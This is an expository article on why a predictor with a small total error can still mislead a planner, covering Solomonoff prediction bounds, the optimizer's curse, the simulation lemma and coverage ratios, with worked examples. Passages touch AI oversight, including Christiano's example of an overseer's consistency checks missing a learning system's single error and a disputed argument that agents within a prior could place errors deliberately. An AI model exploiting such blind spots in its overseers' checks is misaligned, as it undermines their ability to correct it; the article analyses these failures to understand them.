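# Adversarially selected prediction errors: why a good predictor may be unsafe to plan with

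## What is a predictive prior, and how does a planner use one?

In the theory of prediction and decision, an adversarially selected prediction error is a mistake in a forecast that occurs where it does the most harm, either because an agent chose where it would occur or because a proof assumes the worst case. Such errors matter whenever someone treats a forecaster's good record as a reason to act on the next forecast.

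A weather service forecasts each evening whether the next day will bring a storm, and over ten years it is right on 3,649 days out of 3,650. The captain of an old ferry unfit for rough water consults it once, before a crossing. The service forecasts calm, a storm comes, and the ferry sinks. The service's accuracy is still 99.97 per cent, because that figure counts every day equally. Only the day of the crossing mattered to the captain. The mistake may have fallen on that day by chance. But a captain who picks the calmest-looking day out of many will tend to pick days that the service has wrongly called calm, and a saboteur could have altered only that day's forecast.

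### Hypotheses, weights and mixtures

A predictive prior is a probability distribution over possible histories. Its user updates it on observations and uses it to forecast what comes next. A history is a string of symbols, and a symbol can stand for a day's weather, a camera image or anything else a computer can store. A hypothesis is a rule that gives a probability to each possible next symbol, given the symbols so far. Its prior weight is the probability assigned to it before any data arrive. A Bayesian mixture combines many hypotheses and forecasts with the weighted average of their predictions.

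For example, a mixture might contain two hypotheses, each with a prior weight of one half. Hypothesis A gives rain a 90 per cent chance every day, and hypothesis B gives it 50 per cent, so the mixture's first forecast is 70 per cent. If it rains, Bayesian updating multiplies each weight by the probability that the hypothesis gave to what happened, then rescales the weights to sum to one. A's weight rises to about 0.64, B's falls to about 0.36, and the next forecast rises to about 76 per cent. Hypotheses that predict better gain weight and the others lose it, but a weight falls to zero only if the hypothesis gave probability zero to something that then occurred.

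The usual score for such forecasts is log loss, which measures surprise in bits. It is minus the base-two logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to the actual outcome. On the rainy day, the mixture's log loss is 0.51 bits and hypothesis A's is 0.15 bits, so the mixture's excess log loss against A is 0.36 bits. The daily losses add up to the log loss of the whole string, because the probability of a string is the product of the probabilities of its symbols.

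The average of the excess over strings drawn from a distribution μ is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence of the mixture from μ. It is never negative, and it is zero when the two distributions agree. It is also asymmetric, because a string that μ almost never produces adds almost nothing to the average, even if the mixture predicts that string very badly.

In 1964, Ray Solomonoff proposed, in effect, that the mixture should include every hypothesis a computer can run and give more weight to those with shorter programs. The Kolmogorov complexity of a string is the length in bits of the shortest program that prints it on a fixed universal machine, meaning a computer that can imitate any other. Likewise, the complexity K of an environment is the length of the shortest program that computes its probabilities. The Solomonoff prior, also called the universal prior, weights each computable environment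 by 2 to the power −K, so each extra bit of program length halves the weight. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (Leike, 2016), a doctoral thesis on agents in unknown environments, also describes the prior in terms of random input. If the universal machine reads a tape of fair coin flips, the prior probability of a string is the chance that the machine's output begins with that string.

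No computer can calculate this prior exactly, so it serves as an ideal to compare practical predictors against. It also depends on an arbitrary choice of machine. Switching machines changes each complexity by at most a constant, but Leike points out that the constant can be large enough to rule out any finite-time guarantee that holds for every machine.

### The classical guarantee

Call the process that in fact generates the observations the true environment, μ, and suppose that the mixture ξ contains it with prior weight w. The mixture is a sum of terms, none of them negative, and one of those terms is w · μ(x). So for every string x,

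ξ(x) ≥ w · μ(x).

Dividing and taking logarithms gives

log₂ (μ(x) / ξ(x)) ≤ log₂ (1/w).

The left-hand side is the mixture's excess log loss on x, compared with a forecaster who knows μ. This excess is at most log₂(1/w) bits for any string of any length. The KL divergence is an average of these excesses, so it has the same upper bound. For the two rain hypotheses, the bound is one bit.

The ceiling in bits also limits the errors in the mixture's probabilities. The squared error at each step is the sum, over every possible next symbol, of the squared difference between the true probability and the mixture's. Hutter explains in *Optimality of Universal Bayesian Sequence Prediction for General Loss and Alphabet* that this error never exceeds the KL divergence of that step, measured with natural logarithms. The expected squared error summed over all steps is therefore at most ln(1/w), which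 is ln 2, or about 0.69, times the ceiling of log₂(1/w) bits. Under the Solomonoff prior, log₂(1/w) is K(μ). *New Error Bounds for Solomonoff Prediction* calls this theorem of Solomonoff's the key result that justifies using his method on long sequences of low complexity.

Suppose an environment's shortest program is 100 bits long. Its prior weight is 2⁻¹⁰⁰, less than one part in 10³⁰, but the total excess log loss is still at most 100 bits, and the total expected squared error at most about 69, over an unlimited number of predictions. Over the first million predictions, the expected squared error averages less than 0.00007 per prediction. If only two symbols are possible, the expected number of forecast probabilities that are off by more than 0.1 is at most about 3,470, however long the sequence runs. If the environment is also deterministic, a forecaster who always names the symbol that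 the mixture favours will be wrong at most 100 times. This is because the mixture gives the actual symbol a probability of one half or less whenever the forecaster is wrong, so each mistake at least halves ξ(x), which can never drop below 2⁻¹⁰⁰.

This is a strong result on weak assumptions, since the days need not resemble one another or be independent. The mixture need not even contain the true environment μ. Hutter shows that if it contains an environment whose KL divergence from μ stays below some constant, the ceiling rises only by that constant. The requirement can't be dropped entirely, though. Leike repeats Shane Legg's argument that for any predictor one can define a sequence that always continues with whichever symbol the predictor rates less likely, so the predictor never learns to predict it. For the Solomonoff prior, such a sequence cannot be computable. If it were, the prior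 would contain it and eventually stop making mistakes on it.

### What the guarantee leaves open

The theorem bounds the total squared error, averaged over the histories that the true environment produces, but it does not limit when the errors occur. The 69 units of squared error may come in year nine, or they may all come in the first week, while the mixture is still shifting weight among its hypotheses. Something like the second case happens in many ordinary problems.

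It is tempting to reply that a forecaster with a long clean record must have most of its errors behind it. The algebra of updating does not bear this out. After a string x, the weight of the true environment has become w · μ(x) / ξ(x), and the same argument as before, started afresh from that moment, puts the ceiling on future expected excess log loss at

log₂ (1/w) − log₂ (μ(x) / ξ(x)),

which is the original ceiling minus the excess already suffered. A mixture that has so far matched μ perfectly has used up none of its allowance. In the 100-bit case, ten faultless years leave the whole 100 bits available. Of course a ceiling is only a ceiling and the errors need never come, but the clean record is not what rules them out. Someone who has made observations and wants a bound on the errors still ahead has to do more work, which Chernov, Hutter and Schmidhuber (2007), in *Algorithmic Complexity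 Bounds on Future Prediction Errors*, undertake. Their bound depends on how complex μ remains once one has the data, and on how untypical of μ those data are.

### Decisions that leave the world alone

For one class of decisions the guarantee carries over almost intact. Hutter gives the example of someone who hears a weather forecast and then takes either an umbrella or sunglasses. The umbrella costs 0.1 on a sunny day and 0.3 on a rainy one; the sunglasses cost nothing in sunshine and 1 in rain. With those numbers the umbrella is the better choice whenever the chance of rain exceeds one in eight. Suppose the person always takes whichever item has the lower expected loss according to the mixture. Let L be the total expected loss of a rival who knows μ, and D the KL divergence in natural logarithms. Then the person's extra loss is at most

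2D + 2√(L · D).

In the 100-bit environment, D is at most about 69. If the rival loses 10,000 units over the years, the person using the mixture loses at most about 1,800 more. If the rival loses a million, the extra loss is below 17,000, or under two per cent, so good prediction does lead to good decisions here.

The bound assumes that every loss lies between 0 and 1 and that the action has no influence on what happens next. We can rescale any bounded loss to meet the first condition, but one unit then represents the loss on the worst possible day. If the worst day means losing a ferry, the bound allows for the loss of well over a hundred ferries. The second condition holds when the forecaster's client is only choosing what to wear for the weather, but it fails for more consequential actions.

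### Planning with a prior

A planner acts on its environment, and its later observations depend on what it did. Leike describes a cycle in which the agent takes an action, receives an observation and a numerical reward, and acts again. In this setting, an environment assigns probabilities to the next observation based on the history and the latest action. A policy specifies what the agent does after every possible history. The value of a policy in an environment is the expected total reward from following it there from now on, usually with distant rewards discounted. More generally, expected utility can replace reward.

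Under a mixture, the value of a policy is the average of its values in all the hypotheses, each with its current weight:

V(π) = Σ w(ν | history) · V_ν(π),

where π is the policy and the sum runs over the hypotheses ν. To plan with a prior is to choose the policy for which this number is highest. The planner whose prior is Solomonoff's is known as AIXI. It comes from Hutter's work on universal artificial intelligence, and it is a mathematical ideal that no machine can run.

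A planner uses forecasts at every branch of its calculation. To value an action, it needs the probability of each observation that might follow, then the best next action after each observation, and so on out to its horizon. With two actions and two possible observations per step, a plan only ten steps deep involves 4¹⁰ histories, a little over a million, of which only one will happen. Forecasts about what follows from the actions actually taken are called on-path, and they will be tested against what happens. Off-path forecasts are about actions that the planner considers and rejects. For example, a captain who stays in port will see whether the storm came but will never learn whether the hull would have held. Off-path forecasts still affect the choice, because the planner picks the action whose forecast consequences are better than those of the alternatives.

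The prediction theorem covers only the on-path forecasts. When any fixed policy runs in the true environment, the mixture's forecasts of the policy's consequences will be good in the sense above. Leike proves the corresponding statement for values, that the planner's estimate of its own policy's value converges to the truth if the mixture contains the true environment. Leike also stresses in the same thesis that nothing similar follows for actions the agent does not take, because it receives no evidence about them. According to *Approximate Universal Prediction under Interaction* (2026), the gap between accurate prediction along the path an agent follows and successful control is well known.

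Planning also has an optimality theorem. According to *From AGI to ASI* (2026), AIXI maximises expected reward averaged over all computable environments, weighted by the universal prior, but it does not collect the highest reward in each individual environment. The prediction theorem instead averages over what happens in the true environment. Together, the theorems show that the prior predicts the true environment well and that the planner maximises expected reward under the prior, but neither shows that the planner does well in the true environment.

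How much this matters depends on where the permitted errors fall, which could be anywhere. One much-disputed argument says they could even fall wherever agents described by hypotheses inside the Solomonoff prior want them to. So when does a small total error in predicting what happens justify trusting the same prior to choose what to do?

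## How can a small total error still be a disaster?

The prediction theorem bounds the sum of a predictor's errors, but the harm from each error also scales with how much depended on that prediction. Two predictors with the same total error can therefore cause very different losses, as can one predictor used by two different users.

### Two errors in a million forecasts

Suppose a bank is considering one-season loans to a million farms. The loan would be one unit for each of 999,999 farms and a million units for the remaining one. A farm repays its loan if its harvest succeeds and repays nothing if it fails. A predictor gives the probability that each farm's harvest will succeed, and the bank lends only where that probability is at least 1,023 in 1,024, or about 99.9 per cent. The stakes of a forecast are the amount of utility that depends on the forecast being right, so they are 1,000,000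 for the farm with the large loan and 1 for each of the others.

If the predictor gives a harvest 1,023 chances in 1,024 of succeeding and the harvest fails, its log loss on that farm is 10 bits. Suppose its total excess log loss over the season is 20 bits, measured against an ideal forecaster who knows how every harvest will turn out. The predictor can then make two such errors if it matches the ideal forecaster on every other farm, which gives it 999,998 correct forecasts out of a million. The bank's loss depends on which two farms it gets wrong.

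An error is scattered if where it falls does not depend on the stakes. If the predictor missed two hailstorms, for example, those errors would be scattered, because hail is no more likely to hit the farm with the large loan than any other. The average stake is just under 2 units, so two scattered errors cost the bank about 4 units in expectation. The bank would almost always lose 2 units, but with a probability of two in a million it would lose 1,000,001.

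An error is planner-selected if it matters because a search for high predicted value leads to it. Suppose the bank hasn't yet decided who gets the large loan. Most farms grow wheat and offer 5 per cent interest, but two want to try a new crop and offer 20 per cent. The predictor has seen very little of this crop and wrongly gives each of the two farms a 1,023 in 1,024 chance of a harvest. If the bank ranks the farms by predicted return, these two come top, one of them gets the million, and the bank loses 1,000,001 units. The predictor made two errors, just as it did with the hail, but this time the bank, without meaning to, gave the large loan to a farm the predictor was wrong about, because it ranked farms by predicted return.

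An error is adversarially selected if it falls where it does the most harm, either because an agent put it there or because a proof considers the worst case. Suppose the bank has already promised the large loan to a particular farm. The farmer knows that blight will kill the crop and that the predictor relies on soil samples, so he sends in clean soil from somewhere else. The bank again loses 1,000,001 units if the other error falls on a small loan, but this time the large loan was fixed first and the farmer caused the error on it. A proof can have the same effect without a dishonest farmer, because a guarantee for every predictor with 20 bits of excess loss has to cover the one that errs on the large loan. Whether hypotheses in the Solomonoff prior could place errors as the farmer does is a separate dispute.

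The distinction affects what the bank can do. If it drew lots for the large loan, a new-crop farm would have only a two-in-a-million chance of winning, and the expected loss would drop back to about 4 units. But drawing lots would not stop a farmer from swapping the soil samples after winning the draw.

Demski and Garrabrant (2019) draw a related distinction in *Embedded Agency*, a survey of open problems about agents that are part of the world they act on. They distinguish between forms of Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to become a worse guide once people optimise for it. In the regressional form, the option with the highest score also tends to be overestimated, much as in the bank's ranking. In the adversarial form, other agents exploit the score, as the farmer did.

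### Stakes multiplied by errors

In general, if forecast number t has stake s and error e, the total loss over n forecasts is

Σ sₜ · eₜ = E · s̄ + n · Cov(s, e),

where E is the total error, s̄ is the average stake, and Cov is the covariance, which is positive when errors tend to be larger where the stakes are higher. If the errors are scattered, the covariance is zero on average and the expected loss is the total error times the average stake. If something selects the errors, the loss can rise as far as the total error times the largest stake. For the bank, counting each misjudged farm as an error of 1, those two figures are about 4 and 2,000,000. (The real worst case is about half of 2,000,000, because only one farm has a million-unit loan and it can fail only once.) Log loss measures the size of the errors and is blind to the covariance, so improving the score lowers the ceiling on the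 loss without revealing how close to the ceiling one is.

The guarantee from the umbrella example accordingly grows with the largest stake. Hutter (2001), in *General Loss Bounds for Universal Sequence Prediction*, shows that it still holds if the losses differ from one step to the next and even depend on the history so far. Against a rival who would lose nothing, it comes to

2 · Δ · D,

where D is again the KL divergence in natural logarithms and Δ is the difference between the largest and smallest possible losses. For the bank, D is about 13.9 and Δ is a million, which gives a bound of about 27.7 million units. The bank lent slightly less than two million in total, so the theorem is true here and of no use. For actions that influence what happens next, Demski and Garrabrant point out, the existing optimality results for AIXI require the true environment to be among the prior's hypotheses,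 which the prediction bound does not.

The bank could require more certainty when more is at stake. A total excess of 20 bits means that the predictor never gave the actual outcome a probability below 2⁻²⁰, a little under one in a million. If the bank made the large loan only when the predicted chance of failure was smaller than that, it could not lose the money. But each extra bit of permitted error halves the chance of failure that the bank can accept. In the 100-bit environment described earlier, the predicted chance of failure would have to be below one in 10³⁰, which is too low for any farm to meet.

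A forecast can also have high stakes because many other answers depend on it, even when no large sum depends on it directly. In *Handling adversarial errors*, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano (writing as paulfchristiano, 2016) gives an arithmetical example. An overseer asks a learning system whether the number of primes between 1 and 8,000 is even or odd. To check the answer, the overseer asks the same question about 1 to 4,000 and 4,001 to 8,000, and rewards the original answer if it is consistent with these two. The overseer then picks one of the halves, splits it again, and continues until the system has to make a claim about a single number, which a person checks by hand.

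Suppose the system's only mistake is about whether 1 is prime. All its answers are consistent with one another, but its answer to the original question is wrong. Only one check in 8,000 ends at the number 1, so on average the system will give the wrong answer 8,000 times before anybody corrects it, even though it has made only one error by one natural way of counting.

Christiano concedes in the same piece that an algorithm may work in practice even if a few adversarially placed errors would break it. He still thinks we should either find an assumption that rules out the damaging errors or be sceptical of the algorithm. This seems right for the prime-counting scheme, since the analysis exposes a real flaw in it. The checks hardly ever reach the question on which everything depends. He also describes two situations in which something might actually choose the errors, and calls both outlandish.

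### Predictors that only approximate a mixture

The ceiling on total error discussed so far applies to an exact Bayesian mixture. No trained system computes such a mixture exactly, and *Approximate Solomonoff Induction* (Li and Teng, 2026) shows what happens to the ceiling when a predictor only approximates one.

They start from a way of training a neural network to behave like a mixture. Each training sequence comes from an environment picked at random according to the prior weights, and the network learns to predict the next symbol. If it reaches the lowest possible average log loss on such sequences, its forecasts are those of the mixture ξ. Suppose instead that training stops with a predictor ρ whose average log loss over a whole sequence is η bits above the minimum. This approximation gap η equals the KL divergence of ρ from ξ. In an environment with prior weight w, Li and Teng prove,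 the total expected squared error of ρ is at most

1.1 · (log₂(1/w) + η/w),

where 1.1 is a rounded constant. The first term in the brackets is the familiar allowance for the exact mixture. The second is the price of approximation, and dividing by w can make it enormous. For a gap of 0.001 bits and a weight of 2⁻²⁰, η/w is about 1,049, against 20 for the first term. With a weight of 2⁻¹⁰⁰ it is about 10²⁷, which is no limit at all for practical purposes.

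The division by w arises because a history can be much rarer in training than in the environment that produces it. An environment of weight 2⁻²⁰ supplies about one training sequence in a million. An error that occurs only in that environment therefore adds about a millionth of its size to the training loss, but anyone using the predictor in that environment faces the full error.

Li and Teng construct predictors that are as bad as the term η/w allows, so the term isn't an artefact of a loose proof.

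1. Take an environment that always produces the same sequence. Li and Teng use one that opens with a block of symbols too irregular to have a short description and then produces zeros forever.
2. Let q be the probability that the mixture gives to the opening block. This can't be smaller than w, and the irregularity of the block keeps it within a constant factor of w. To keep the arithmetic simple, let q equal w, at 2⁻²⁰.
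3. Build a predictor that copies the mixture everywhere except after this block. There, for the next N symbols of the sequence, it gives 0 and 1 a probability of one half each.
4. Work out the cost in training. The block opens a training sequence with probability q, and each altered forecast then adds at most one bit, so the gap is at most qN. A gap of 0.001 bits pays for N = 1,048 altered forecasts.
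5. Run the predictor in the chosen environment. The block now appears every time. Each altered forecast has a squared error of one half, so the total is 524.

The resulting predictor is within a thousandth of a bit of the ideal mixture, yet it treats 1,048 zeros in a row as coin flips. The ideal mixture's total squared error in the same environment would be below 14. Coin-flip forecasts at least look uncertain, but the same error allowance could instead include 104 confident mistakes of 10 bits each, like the bank's. Under the Solomonoff prior, the construction works for infinitely many environments and for any gap above zero.

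If we instead average over environments using the prior weights, the extra squared error due to approximation is at most 0.69 times η, or less than 0.0007 for a gap of 0.001. The two results are compatible because an error of 524 in an environment of weight 2⁻²⁰ adds only 0.0005 to the average. Stakes and errors are related in the same way as in the bank example, with environments in place of farms. A low average is reassuring if the user will face many environments in roughly the proportions of the prior, but less so if the user faces a single, rare environment.

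Li and Teng also cover intermediate cases, in which the environments have different weights in use than in training, but no weight has grown by more than a factor of C. The average extra error, measured against the best mixture for the new weights, is then at most of order log C + Cη. For C = 1,000 and a gap of 0.001 bits, their exact formula gives about 12. This suggests a partial remedy of training more on rare environments that matter. If a tenth of the training sequences came from an important family of environments, the bound for that family would depend on that share instead of the family's original rarity. But the bound is an average over the family, so the predictor could still do badly on a rare member. Li and Teng also consider training on a higher power of the log loss, which penalizes rare large surprises more heavily. With the square, for instance, the square root of η/w replaces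 η/w in the bound, with η now measured on the new loss, but the bound also gains a term that grows slowly with sequence length.

The bad predictor in the construction is designed by someone who knows the target environment and puts all the allowed error there. Nothing in the theorem suggests that ordinary training would do this, and a worst case in a proof is not evidence that real errors fall in such places. Li and Teng offer the average-case result as a possible reason why trained models do well on benchmarks, which average over many tasks. However, η may be hard to determine. A learner with a finite sample may give zero probability to an event it never saw, which makes the gap infinite. The paper is a preprint from October 2026, and Li and Teng say in the acknowledgements that they used AI tools to develop and draft all the proofs, which they then checked and revised, though the rare-prefix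 construction is short enough to check by hand.

### After a rare event

Errors can be hidden in this way even when the environment isn't rare. Another October 2026 preprint, *Approximate Universal Prediction under Interaction*, examines how good an approximate predictor remains after a particular history. If the history has probability p in the training data, the gap for everything that follows it can be as large as η/p, but no larger.

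A two-round example in the preprint shows that the factor 1/p is unavoidable. Suppose an alarm sounds in one factory run out of a million, and the backup pump always fails after it. The predictor gives the alarm its correct probability and is right about everything that happens without it, but after an alarm it gives the pump an even chance of working. Its expected excess log loss over a whole run is one bit times one in a million, or a millionth of a bit. Once the alarm has sounded, the excess is one full bit. If a working pump is worth 1 and a failed pump 0, the predicted value after an alarm is off by a half, however rare the alarm is. If the expected excess loss were a hundred-thousandth of a bit per run, the predictor could give the pump a 1,023 in 1,024 chance of working after an alarm.

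The preprint also proves a limit on how widespread such errors can be. For any set of histories in which none is the beginning of another, the gaps that follow them, each weighted by its history's probability, cannot add up to more than η. If the factory had a million equally likely signals and exactly one sounded in every run, an η of a millionth of a bit would allow a one-bit error after only one of them. So the predictor will be accurate after most rare events, but the theorem doesn't identify the exceptions.

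The error can also fall after the alarm without an adversary. Predictors have little data about rare situations, and many emergencies are rare, so errors can coincide with high stakes. The preprint notes that safety-critical histories may be rare in training. It also cautions that its bounds describe worst cases and do not explain the behaviour of any trained network. Whether real predictors are worse after rare and important events has to be measured, and poor predictions there would barely affect a score averaged over ordinary runs, because the factory's alarm sounds only about once in a million runs.

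The alarm is rare because of how the factory works. Other histories are rare in the training data only because the behaviour policy, the way of choosing actions that produced the data, seldom chose the action that leads to them. A planner that rates that action highly can take it every time. The preprint's further theorems deal with such planners.

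## Why does planning lead towards a model's errors?

The bank gave its million-unit loan to a new-crop farm because its own ranking put that farm first, not because anyone deceived it. Anyone who compares options using imperfect estimates and picks the one that looks best runs the same risk of choosing an overestimated option, even if no individual estimate is biased towards optimism.

### The optimizer's curse

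Suppose a company must choose one of three projects, not knowing that they are equally good. An analyst estimates the value of each. Every estimate is either one unit too high or one unit too low, with equal probability, and the three errors are independent. The estimates are unbiased, meaning that each is right on average. The company picks the project with the highest estimate. That estimate is too low only if all three are, which happens one time in eight, so on average the company overestimates its chosen project by 7/8 − 1/8 = 3/4 of a unit. With ten projects, the chance that all the estimates are too low is one in 1,024, so the company will nearly always expect one unit more than it gets.

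Smith and Winkler named this effect in *The Optimizer's Curse* (2006). Their examples use normally distributed errors, which have no upper limit, so the overestimate keeps growing as the number of options increases. *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* (Ben-Haim, 2019) reproduces the figures. With three equally good options, the average overestimate is 0.85 standard deviations of the error, and with ten it is 1.54. A textbook passage quoted in the blog post *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* gives about two for thirty options.

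The proof is short and works for unbiased errors of any shape. Call the chosen option c and the truly best option b. Then

estimate(c) − value(c) ≥ estimate(c) − value(b) ≥ estimate(b) − value(b).

The left-hand inequality holds because no option is worth more than b, and the right-hand one holds because no option has a higher estimate than c. The estimates do not affect which option is best, so estimate(b) − value(b) averages zero. The overestimate of the chosen option therefore averages zero or more.

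Errors do less harm when the options share them. If an oil company compares several ways of developing one field, a wrong figure for the amount of oil in the ground raises or lowers all the estimates together, so the comparison doesn't favour the plan that was most overestimated. In Smith and Winkler's two-option example, the average overestimate disappears if the errors are perfectly correlated.

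A planner can overestimate an option without choosing badly. The company with three equal projects is disappointed, but it could not have chosen better. Gelman (2026), in *The optimizer's curse*, says the curse lies in the inflated estimate, not in the decision. *Valuing Winners* (2026), on randomized experiments, also separates the overestimate from the regret, the value lost by not picking the best option. It shows that the best statistical correction depends on which of the two one wants to reduce.

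If the options differ in value, noise can also cause regret. Suppose three options are spaced one standard deviation of the error apart. The best option has the highest estimate 73 per cent of the time, and the average overestimate is 0.54 standard deviations. At a spacing of two standard deviations, the figures are 92 per cent and 0.21. Smith and Winkler's *Correction* (2007) gives these overestimates. The original paper gave 0.22 and 0.05, so the overestimate shrinks more slowly with wider spacing than they first reported.

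The problem is worse when some estimates are noisier than others. A reader's comment on *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* describes ten boxes of gold coins, each with a label that estimates its contents. One label is exact and reads 50. Each of the other nine labels is the true number of coins plus the difference between two rolls of a twenty-sided die. These nine boxes each contain 45 coins, but the highest of their labels reads 60. Someone who picks the box with the highest label gets 45 coins instead of 50. A search for the highest estimate tends to end at options with noisy estimates, as the bank's search did at the new-crop farms.

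### The Bayesian correction

Smith and Winkler's remedy is to treat each estimate as evidence about an option's value and to combine it with a prior before choosing. If both the true values and the errors are normally distributed, the corrected estimate is

m + (τ² / (τ² + σ²)) · (estimate − m),

where m is the average true value, τ is the standard deviation of the true values, and σ is that of the errors. The noisier an estimate is, the closer the formula moves it to the average. If all the options are equal, τ is zero, every corrected estimate is m, and the disappointment is gone.

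For the noisy boxes, σ is about 8.2 coins. Suppose we know that boxes of this kind hold 45 coins on average, with a standard deviation of 5. The formula keeps 27 per cent of the distance from the average, so the label of 60 becomes about 49. The exact label stays at 50, and we pick the right box. But if we had wrongly assumed a standard deviation of 10, the label of 60 would have become 54, and we would have picked the wrong box again.

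So the correction requires knowing how noisy the estimates are and how much the true values vary. Smith and Winkler acknowledge this, and Ben-Haim asks where these distributions are supposed to come from. The guarantee of no disappointment is also an average over the prior, so it holds when problems occur with the frequencies the prior assigns them.

A planner that uses an exact Bayesian mixture already makes this correction, because its values combine prior and evidence. If its environment were drawn at random from its prior, it would on average get the value it predicted. The curse can still affect it if the prior misjudges its environment. It can also affect a planner that approximates the mixture, because searching for high predicted value then favours plans whose value the approximation overestimates.

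### From one choice to many

A planner compares options at every branch. Gelman describes a decision tree in which an analyst picks the option with the higher estimate at each decision point, then averages over the situations that might arise. The average is too high because each estimate in it was selected for being the higher one. Suppose a plan has ten steps with two equally good actions at each, and every estimate is again one unit too high or too low. The planner overestimates the better-looking action by half a unit on average, so it overestimates the whole plan by five units. The average error for a plan picked at random would be zero.

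Errors about where an action leads can also build up over time. The standard result here is the simulation lemma from reinforcement learning, the study of agents that learn from rewards. Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, credit it to work by Kearns and Singh published in 2002. Suppose a model gets the rewards right, but in each state its probabilities for the next state differ from the true ones by up to ε in total. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the agent discounts the future by a factor γ per step, the model's value for any policy is off by at most

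γε / (2(1 − γ)²).

With γ = 0.99, a policy's total discounted reward can be at most 100. If ε is 0.01, meaning that the model puts half a percentage point of probability in the wrong place, the bound is 49.5. Lobel and Parr prove that the exact worst case is about 33 and construct an example that reaches it. In their example, the agent really stays forever in a state with a reward of 1 per step, but the model gives it a half per cent chance at each step of moving permanently to a state with no reward. The error at each step is small, but over a long enough future the model predicts that this move is almost certain. Ross and Bagnell analysed a similar build-up in imitation learning, where one small mistake can take the learner into situations absent from its training data and lead to more mistakes.

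A planner that uses such a model can choose a policy whose value falls short of the best policy's by up to twice the largest error in the model's value estimates, because the model may overestimate the chosen policy and underestimate the best one. The lemma also requires the model to be nearly right for every action in every state. A variant in *Off-policy evaluation for MDPs with unknown structure* (2015) requires this only for the policy being evaluated. A low training loss doesn't guarantee either condition, because it means only that the predictor is accurate on average over the situations in its data, and the planner chooses its policy after training.

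### Coverage

Richard Suwandi's *Approximate Universal Prediction under Interaction*, the preprint with the alarm example, examines how far that accuracy extends to a new policy. As before, a predictor ρ approximates the mixture ξ with a gap of η bits, this time measured on histories that a behaviour policy β produces. The coverage ratio κ compares a new policy π with β. It is the probability that π reaches a given history and next action, divided by the probability that β does, at whichever history and action make this ratio largest. Both probabilities are computed under ξ. If π always opens a valve that β opened in one run out of a thousand, κ is at least 1,000.

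The gap under the new policy is then at most κη. The two policies differ only in how often they reach each situation, and the predictor makes the same forecast in a given situation whichever policy reached it. Each forecast error therefore counts at most κ times as much as it did in training. If β never took some action that π takes, κ is infinite, and the predictor could forecast anything after that action even with a training gap of zero.

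Suwandi's theorem applies to a policy that a planner selects with the predictor's help, but it does not limit how large κ can be for such a policy. One of his examples shows how large it can get. An operator sets a machine's 20 switches one after another to 0 or 1, sees nothing until the end, and then either wins a prize worth 1 or gets nothing. All but one of the 1,048,576 possible settings win half the time, and the predictor forecasts these correctly. The setting with every switch at 0 wins a quarter of the time, but the predictor forecasts that it wins three quarters of the time.

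If the training data come from random settings, the all-zeros setting turns up about once in a million runs. The wrong forecast then costs ½ · log₂ 3, or about 0.79 bits, so the gap is

η = 0.79 / 1,048,576 ≈ 7.6 × 10⁻⁷ bits.

The predictor would look perfect on any ordinary test. But the planner compares all the settings and always chooses the one with a forecast of 0.75 over the million with a forecast of 0.5. That setting returns only 0.25 on average, while any other would have returned 0.5. The planner therefore loses a quarter of the range of possible returns, whereas choosing a setting at random would lose about a quarter of a millionth of that range on average.

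This example doesn't require a hostile agent or an error in a special place. If the predictor had overrated some other setting in the same way, the planner would have found that one instead. A randomly placed error becomes a planner-selected error as soon as someone searches all the options. Suwandi adds that a very short program can print a string of zeros. The data therefore may not cover a plan even if it is simple.

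The planner can also check every setting here only because the example is small. A planner with a weaker search might never find the overrated setting, and would be safer as a result. But this safety is unreliable, because a better search would remove it even if the predictor stayed the same.

### How much value can a planner lose?

A coverage ratio depends on the single worst-covered situation, however unlikely it is. For planning, Suwandi gives a more forgiving bound. Let returns lie between 0 and 1, and choose a threshold c of at least 1. Call a branch poorly covered if the new policy reaches it more than c times as often as the behaviour policy did. Let δ(c) be the probability that the new policy enters any such branch during a run. Then the predictor's value for the policy differs from the ideal mixture's value by at most

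δ(c) + √(0.35 · c · η),

where 0.35 is a rounded constant and any threshold c may be used.

The argument follows a run up to the moment when it first enters a poorly covered branch.

1. Before that moment, each forecast error counts at most c times as much as in training, so the gap is at most cη.
2. Pinsker's inequality, a standard result in probability theory, turns a gap of D bits into a difference of at most √(0.35 · D) in the probability of any event. For returns between 0 and 1, the same limit applies to expected returns. *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* (2023) gives a form of the simulation lemma that likewise bounds the difference in value by the distance between two distributions over histories.
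3. After that moment, the bound assumes that the forecasts are worthless. This costs at most the full range of returns, which is 1, and it happens with probability δ(c).

If η is a millionth of a bit and c is 1,000, the square-root term is about 0.019. If the policy also has a one per cent chance of trying something that the behaviour policy never did, κ is infinite but the bound is still below 0.03. For the switches, the bound does not rule out a large error. With c = 1,048,576, there are no poorly covered branches and the square-root term is 0.52. The predictor's value for the all-zeros setting is off by 0.50.

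We still need the probability δ(c) when the training gap is zero, as a simple case shows. Suppose the behaviour policy always takes a safe action with reward 0, and a new policy takes a different action with probability q. That action always gives a reward of 1, but the predictor forecasts 0. The training gap is zero because the data never include this action, yet the predictor underestimates the new policy's value by exactly q.

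The square root is also necessary. Suppose a safe action succeeds half the time and a risky one succeeds 49 per cent of the time, but the predictor gives the risky one 51 per cent. The behaviour policy takes the risky action in one run out of a hundred, so the coverage ratio is 100. The gap is about 0.0000115 bits, and κη is about 0.0012. The planner takes the risky action and loses 0.01, which is more than eight times κη. Cutting that loss to a tenth requires cutting the gap to a hundredth. Near a tie, a tiny prediction error can reverse the planner's choice while barely increasing log loss.

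To bound what the planner loses by its choice, we apply the value bound twice, for the same reason as in the simulation lemma. We apply it once to the policy the planner picked and once to the policy that is best according to the ideal mixture, so the behaviour policy has to cover both. In another of Suwandi's examples, the safe action pays off half the time, and an untried action would pay off 90 per cent of the time, but the predictor gives the untried action only 10 per cent. A planner that trusts this forecast keeps taking the safe action. The behaviour policy did the same, so the training gap is zero and κ for the planner's own policy is 1. Every forecast about the actions the planner takes is exactly right. It still loses 2/5 of the range of returns and never observes any evidence of the loss, whereas a planner that takes an overrated action can observe that it pays off less often than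 forecast.

### When the best policy is clearly best

The planner has less to fear if its options are well separated. Suppose it chooses from a finite set of policies, all with a coverage ratio of at most κ, and let Δ be the difference in value between the best policy and the next best, according to the ideal mixture. If several policies tie for best, Δ is the distance to the best of the others. Suwandi shows that the planner's loss is then at most the smaller of

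√(1.4 · κη) and 1.4 · κη / Δ.

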